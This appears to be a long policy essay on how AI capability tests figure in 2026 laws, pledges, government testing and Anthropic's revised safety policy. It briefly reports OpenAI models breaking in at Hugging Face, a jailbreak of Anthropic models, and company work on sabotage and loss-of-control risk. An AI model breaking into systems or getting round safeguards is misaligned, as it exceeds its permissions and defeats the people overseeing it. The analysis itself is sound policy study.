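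In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about the use of human studies in AI research. Technical researchers favoured human studies less than those who study AI in its social setting did, and they collaborated across disciplines the least, although interviewees described uplift trials as the method of choice for many. This suggests that technical researchers accept human research more readily when it produces a number. One technical researcher complained that red-teaming reports often describe successful attacks in too little detail for anyone to reproduce them.

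Researchers in every area valued human studies more than their current practice reflected. They rated lack of time as the largest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had planned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and their interviewees probably already leaned towards human research, so the survey may understate resistance to it. Bo and colleagues also warned against "human-washing", or including people only to make a study look valid.

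In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied reporting on issues that dangerous-capability tests do not cover, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, for level of detail. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Only about 8% of their release reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

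Reuel and colleagues did not measure whether tests for catastrophic risks had pushed the other work aside. They excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute from their data because those dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The developers they interviewed gave commercial and political reasons for neglecting that work. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often ran only if they helped the business or regulation required them.

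### Why influence is hard to trace

Ahmed and colleagues also argued that the spread of the community's members through companies, universities and policy organisations ensured that it would keep shaping the global debate about AI. Where people work shows that they have the opportunity to influence a decision, but showing that they did influence it requires evidence that the decision would otherwise have gone differently, such as successive drafts of a policy or an account from someone who was present.

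Ethnographers are good at gathering this sort of evidence when an organisation lets them in, because they can watch a team drop an objection or decide that a proposed test is not serious. AI companies and evaluators rarely offer such access, which is partly why *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on 22 interviews, several of them with students. Interviews can reveal why people think they do something, but a tester who has never considered inviting a social scientist is unlikely to mention that. A second study, on the working practices of alignment researchers, is more relevant to the question. Ahmed presented it at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, while it was still in progress.

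Text analysis can cover thousands of papers and reveal a gap between two fields that no single reader would notice, but it cannot show why the gap exists. Researchers may ignore each other out of hostility or because they have different problems to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that funding and lobbying might be the main causes of open conflict between the fields, and that their method could not detect this. Analyzing papers also misses the arguments on forums like LessWrong, where much of the AI safety community's discussion takes place.

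### Britain's safety institute becomes a security institute

In one case a government redrew the boundary publicly and gave its reasons. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government statement in Computer Weekly, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) repeated the security rationale ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. A written statement of the same date, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), kept risks "from the models themselves" within the institute's mission.

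People disagreed about whether anything had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Kyle insisted that the work would stay the same, although his department's press release called the announcement a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, pointed to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses.

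If Hogarth was right, the new name only made clear that researchers on bias had never had much of a place at the institute, whereas if the critics were right, ministers had just taken that place away. Either way, the institute kept the catastrophic risks that evaluators test for and left out bias, as the boundary-work argument predicts. The case is much weaker evidence about who caused this, because Kyle gave national security and crime as his reasons and removed "safety", the word that the AI safety community uses for itself.

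### The contest over evaluators in September 2026

Nineteen months later, the established evaluators were themselves under suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside testers, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported many questions about the testers' science and independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report, found that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing groups too close to the leading companies. METR had investigated the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, and critics singled out people there for ties to effective altruism and the industry. METR replied that it took no funding from the companies that build frontier models.

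There were several other candidates. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluated AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, argued that many existing evaluations missed how often a model introduces security flaws into software and how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. His company stood to gain from this criticism, but it could still be correct. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. The labs would supply the expertise, but fierce competitors would have to cooperate. A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a programmer famous for his work on video games.

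The White House's suspicion resembles Ahmed and colleagues' criticism, since both concern a small circle of people with shared convictions. But the proposed remedies had little in common with what academic critics want. Nobody in Curi's report suggested adding social scientists or people harmed by AI systems. The candidates were all technical experts, who would have competed for the evaluators' job without changing it much.

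AI companies and safety officials answered that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people who had worked at frontier companies were well suited to judge what a model can do. Their argument has some merit, because getting a model's best performance takes practice with similar models, and an inexperienced tester may report a reassuringly low score. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes the closeness partly to academics, most of whom dismissed the subject as fringe until recently. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

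A survey offers some support for the claim that the skills are rare. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 63% of the AI experts who responded did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as money or computing power. It also reports that 58% did not know "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. But these terms come from the safety community, so the survey partly measured who had read its literature. A virologist or a professional hacker could know neither term and still have the expertise a test requires.

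Many people also want to join the field. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder also supports much of the field. Newcomers lack experience with the most advanced models, which they can hardly get while the companies keep those models closed. Hiring habits play a part too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

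In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that leading AI companies had agreed to hire their own external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement followed months of argument over who should be trusted to check the companies.

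## Laws, codes and official agreements that rely on test results

The dispute over who should check AI companies matters to governments because many of their rules now depend on the results. Between 2023 and 2026, officials wrote dangerous-capability tests into voluntary pledges, a European code of practice, two American state laws and a partly classified federal programme. Regulators, governments or investors now accept test results as proof of responsible conduct. Most of these texts call for a company to test its models and report on them, but few make it stop when the results are bad.

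### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House to conduct internal and external red-teaming of future models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to report publicly on what they found. The companies did not name a level of danger at which they would hold a model back, and they faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies that trained models above a set amount of computing power to give the government their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

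At the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union declared that developers of the most powerful AI systems have a special responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models.

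But Britain's new institute had no legal power to demand a model. The government said the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had still not let the institute test their models before release.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further than any earlier pledge. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

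The commitments include a promise to stop, but the company that makes it also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Companies commit to outside evaluation and government advice only "as appropriate". The commitments did give company safety policies official standing. A company that publishes one can present it as fulfilling an international pledge, whatever level of risk the policy accepts.

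Governments also made promises in Seoul, including a statement of intent to support safety institutes. Germany acted on it in June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation. Abdu and Jacobs, two University of Michigan researchers, cite a source that describes such institutes as technically unable to regulate. The institutes inform regulators and test models with the companies' cooperation.

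### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, and the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

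That chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. A company defines its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria for each, and promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searches in good time and finds nobody suitable.

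The company then sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the day of release. The office does not have to approve the report before release, but it can dispute the company's judgement afterwards. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026, a training company's website). It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

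Enforcement after release may be harder than this suggests. Developers must report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The Act treats a model as a component of a system, so it does not specify what counts as a serious incident for the model's developer.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds and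 assesses whether a model has reached them, but the law does not list any tests or set a pass mark.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by reporting that it used none. The developer must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

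New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed this prohibition, among other parts, and brought it close to California's law. The final law mainly requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

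California had already rejected a similar prohibition in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which contains neither the audit requirement nor the prohibition.

Federal law could still override the states. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. A bill with a similar aim later stalled in the House of Representatives, according to Enterprise DNA.

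### Testing by the American government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. No law requires a developer to sign one, and CAISI has no power to stop a model's release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, whose 2024 agreements CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), government evaluators look for national-security risks before a release and can do some of the work in classified settings.

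A second federal programme grew out of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed officials to build a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, consults others and then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

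An executive order on AI sets up a voluntary framework under which the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer can also help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order bars any reading of this part as authority for a mandatory licence or pre-release clearance.

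This is one of the few instruments in which someone other than the company sets the capability threshold, and it is also the hardest to examine. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had met their deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmarking process.

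Two days later Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported one of its provisions, a planned exemption for lower-cost "open" models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The framework was still hidden in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month Stan wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Federal agencies were by then facing a lawsuit amid allegations that the secrecy could conceal manipulation and corruption (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The framework remained hidden in mid-October, when Conner listed which models it covered among the unanswered questions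 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

Keeping a cyber benchmark secret makes sense because publishing it could show attackers what a model can do and help developers train models specifically to score well on it. This is a weaker reason for keeping secret the rules on who gets early access.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, shifts attention from the model to the company's controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider assesses the controls,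 and a board committee oversees them all.

Power described this kind of checking. An auditor could find every layer in order even if the tests missed a dangerous ability. But the accord also requires the company to fix the problems that its checkers identify.

The text creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

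On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

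### The instruments compared

The table lists each text's duties and status in late 2026. "Threshold" here means the level of danger that calls for a response, not the amount of computing power that brings a developer under a law.

| Instrument and status | What companies test for | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the results | Outside evaluation | After a bad result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
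| White House commitments, July 2023: voluntary, largely overtaken by later texts | Misuse, national-security and societal risks | Nobody | The public, through company reports | Promised, in no fixed form | No set response | None |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023: voluntary | National-security, safety and societal risks | Nobody | Companies and governments | By governments, if the company agrees | No set response | None |
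| Seoul commitments, May 2024: voluntary | Severe risks | The company | The public, with exceptions; governments may see more | "As appropriate" | Company promises not to develop or deploy if it cannot reduce the risk enough | None |
| EU AI Act and code: Act binding, code voluntary; enforcement since August 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The AI Office; the public sees a summary where necessary | Required by the code, with two exceptions | Company must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable; Commission can restrict or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
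| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks | The company | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | Not required, but the company must disclose its extent | Company must follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: takes effect January 2027 | Catastrophic risks | The company | The public, in summary; a state office | Not required | Company must follow its own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
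| CAISI agreements: active with five companies | National-security risks | No public threshold | The government and the company | The government is the outside tester | No power to block | None |
| Executive order and framework: complete since August 2026, unpublished in mid-October | Advanced cyber capabilities | The NSA director | The government; developers "as appropriate" | By the government, if the company takes part | Up to 30 days of early government access | None in the order |
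| White House accord, September 2026: voluntary | Capabilities and alignment | No common threshold | Auditors and a board committee | An independent check of the company's controls | Company fixes the problem | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026: voluntary | No common list reported | No common threshold | Signatories share incident alerts | "Where appropriate" | No set response reported | None reported |

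### Duties to stop, and the power to block

Only the Seoul commitments and the European code contain a general promise not to proceed, and under both, the company is the first to judge its own model. The California and New York laws penalise a company that departs from its published framework, so they can make a promise to stop legally binding, but they impose no duty to stop if the framework contains no such promise.

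Among the authorities in the table, the Commission has the clearest power to act against a model because of evaluation results. It does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the first four months of enforcement.

The American government used an export law to take two AI models off the market in 2026. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented.

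According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all releases.

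The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had treated as grounds for an emergency order.

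The episode suggests that governments can do more than applaud what companies do. But it is weak evidence that capability tests constrain anyone, because officials acted after release, in response to a reported weakness in the safeguards, and explained neither the threshold nor the evidence.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order made the later framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then released it broadly after officials agreed. The think tank is critical of the administration, and this article is not independent of the October one on the framework's open questions, because Adam Conner wrote both. Still, a company that had just seen a rival lose its best products would have had good reason to treat a request as an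 instruction. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, made the milder prediction that taking part might become an industry norm.

Critics and companies both see a role for laws that let the government restrict AI models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It regards two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules.

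### Evaluations in the place of standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) question the authority that test results carry in such rules. They begin by defining a technical standard, following the American standards agency NIST, as an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Experts in the subject develop it, and a recognised professional body typically approves and publishes it.

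Most standards are voluntary, so they depend on people accepting the process that produced them. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and procedures for handling objections. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then use an evaluation to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the standard. A company can write its own test, choose it over many competing ones and publish the score. When officials and companies talk about the test as if it were a standard, they give it the authority of a deliberation that never took place. Abdu and Jacobs call this the standards metaphor.

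The metaphor can also transfer authority from one group to another, which is again boundary work, here with a legal consequence. If a test of child safety or election misinformation counts as a standard, the people who wrote it appear qualified to set policy on children or elections. Abdu and Jacobs think this moves decisions away from ordinary politics, and from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection, towards AI companies.

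Abdu and Jacobs cite, as one example, Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He compared AI with aircraft and cars, described AI testing as much less mature, and called for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation while technical experts, many of them in industry, build the tests. A kinder reading is that Amodei was admitting to legislators that the tests could not yet be relied on heavily, which someone trying to pass them off as settled standards would be unlikely to do.

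Their evidence mostly concerns the language companies and agencies use to describe evaluations. They do not trace any regulator's decision to the metaphor or compare such a decision with one made without it. Several of their examples, such as GPT-4 passing the bar exam, are also only loosely related to tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

The legal texts support part of the argument. SB 53 lets each company choose its thresholds and methods, so two companies could both report that a model is below the threshold and mean different things. The NSA's benchmark doesn't meet the definition either, because it is classified rather than published by a professional body for anyone to use.

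The European code fits less well. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from more than a thousand participants, and the AI Act lets companies use it to show compliance until formal European standards exist. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafting. The participants mainly discussed how a company should assess risk. They left each company to propose how much risk is acceptable, which is the more political question.

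Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards before choosing the tests, and to give affected people and specialists in each kind of harm a part in both decisions. They do not object to governing by evaluation itself, but they do not think turning evaluations into standards would be enough to fix its problems. Companies have captured standards too, for instance by promoting complicated ones that smaller competitors struggle to meet.

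### What a measurable rule can do

The main reply is that regulators need something to measure. Without capability tests, legislators would have to rely more on computing power, which can be counted but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Europe and California use computing power only to decide which developers their rules cover. A duty to keep risk "reasonable", with no agreed way to measure it, would leave companies unsure what to do and courts with little to judge their conduct against.

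Measurement can also restrain governments. When officials took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic could answer that rival models found the same flaws, which others could check. A bare statement that the model was dangerous would have been harder to dispute. Waiting for a full standards process also has a drawback, because models change much faster than standards bodies usually work.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a reassuring test report can become evidence against the company that published it if the reassurance was false or misleading. If the company instead reports a danger, someone who later sues over the resulting harm could use the report to argue that the company knew about the risk.

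The first public accusation under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined that capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had complied. A dispute about the meaning of a company's own policy had become a question of state law, and recoupling could begin this way.

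Liability can also discourage a company from testing thoroughly. If it must publish what it finds, a weak test carries less legal risk than a thorough one. The European code requires state-of-the-art elicitation to prevent this, while California's SB 53 sets no minimum. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, it is 0.2% of that revenue per violation, and the share shrinks as the company grows.

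Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they do well in an assessment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies supervised by government certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. That would give companies a strong reason to submit to outside scrutiny, but it would also make a mistaken certificate more harmful, because people harmed by the misuse could lose their claim against the developer.

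For now, the American state laws depend on promises that the companies write themselves. A developer in California that finds its framework too demanding can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

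## Company safety policies and how their rules changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frontier safety policies since first publishing them. Comparing the versions shows what each company first promised to do when a model reached a capability threshold and what it promises now.

### If a model can do this, the company must do that

METR came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR later counted twelve companies with a policy. Anthropic (2026) later described its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it waits if they aren't ready.

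Promising in advance what to do once a model became dangerous appealed to people who disagreed about how soon that would happen, because they could still agree on the response. But a company gives up little by making the promise, and competition may be much fiercer by the time it has to keep it. The company can also weaken the promise without breaking it, by raising the level of ability that counts as dangerous, accepting lighter safeguards or no longer promising to wait.

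Anthropic's first policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

### Eight revisions at Anthropic

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the first version of its policy. Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls on its policy page. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and counting the best attempt. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin between the tested model and the danger level.

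Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet predict it with confidence. A sceptic could object that Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the time allowed. However, Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and by its own assessment its models were still below the harmful thresholds. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores these policies, lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the revision because the new thresholds and safeguards were less precise.

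The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers eight revisions in under three years. The table sorts the main changes by whether they require less or more of the company.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing instead of automatic safeguards | New threshold for advancing AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
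| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | AI-research threshold clarified to mean doubled progress, not doubled productivity | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
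| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold now requires a model to stand in for scarce experts | The same threshold now covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, as well as far worse ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count as acceleration; fewer employees must see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in its public reports |

Of the rule changes made before 2026, the smallest looks most like loosening a standard to make it easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that an employee stealing the model would hardly affect that danger. The argument may be right, but Anthropic made the change only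 eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

### The end of the promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy required specific safeguards at each level and committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

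Anthropic gave up the promise because it predicted a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The October 2024 version had already addressed the same concern in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

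Two promises to delay remain, both tied to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to pause.

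Anthropic also rewrote its policy when one of the old thresholds was close. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but wrote that this was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had dealt with them. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. Instead, the threshold is crossed when a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

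Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, so it didn't use the change to avoid writing one. The new policy also has a separate threshold for AI systems given enough access to sabotage important work, and requires the company to report on that risk.

### Two thresholds reworded as models approached them

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold. Mythos Preview had already met the old wording on a very literal reading. The new wording requires that a model be able to "functionally substitute" for specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic made its close call on Mythos 5 the following month.

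Anthropic had announced the narrower reading in April, so the May revision mostly recorded an interpretation it was already using. The revision made the threshold stricter in one respect, by lowering the amount of harm a weapon must be able to cause to count. Reaching the threshold has milder consequences than one would expect from the old if-then approach. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the threat, but it has not promised to hold the model back.

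The AI-research threshold changed more often. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities. This is a much higher bar, because even faster researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated, with great uncertainty, that doubling overall progress would now take about a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work.

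On 8 July Anthropic revised the threshold again. It would not count as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The cutoff date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report came a week later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic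 leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Zinner traced what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its public share sale. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. In its system card for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model was below the threshold. The next day it stated in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

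This is the best evidence in the revision history that a threshold can hold. Anthropic told investors that the threshold had been met, when it could have reworded it a third time or waited for clearer data. Under the policy, it must now keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It must also get better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached a version of this last goal in October, almost three months early. Security strong enough to resist most state hackers is still only a recommendation for the industry.

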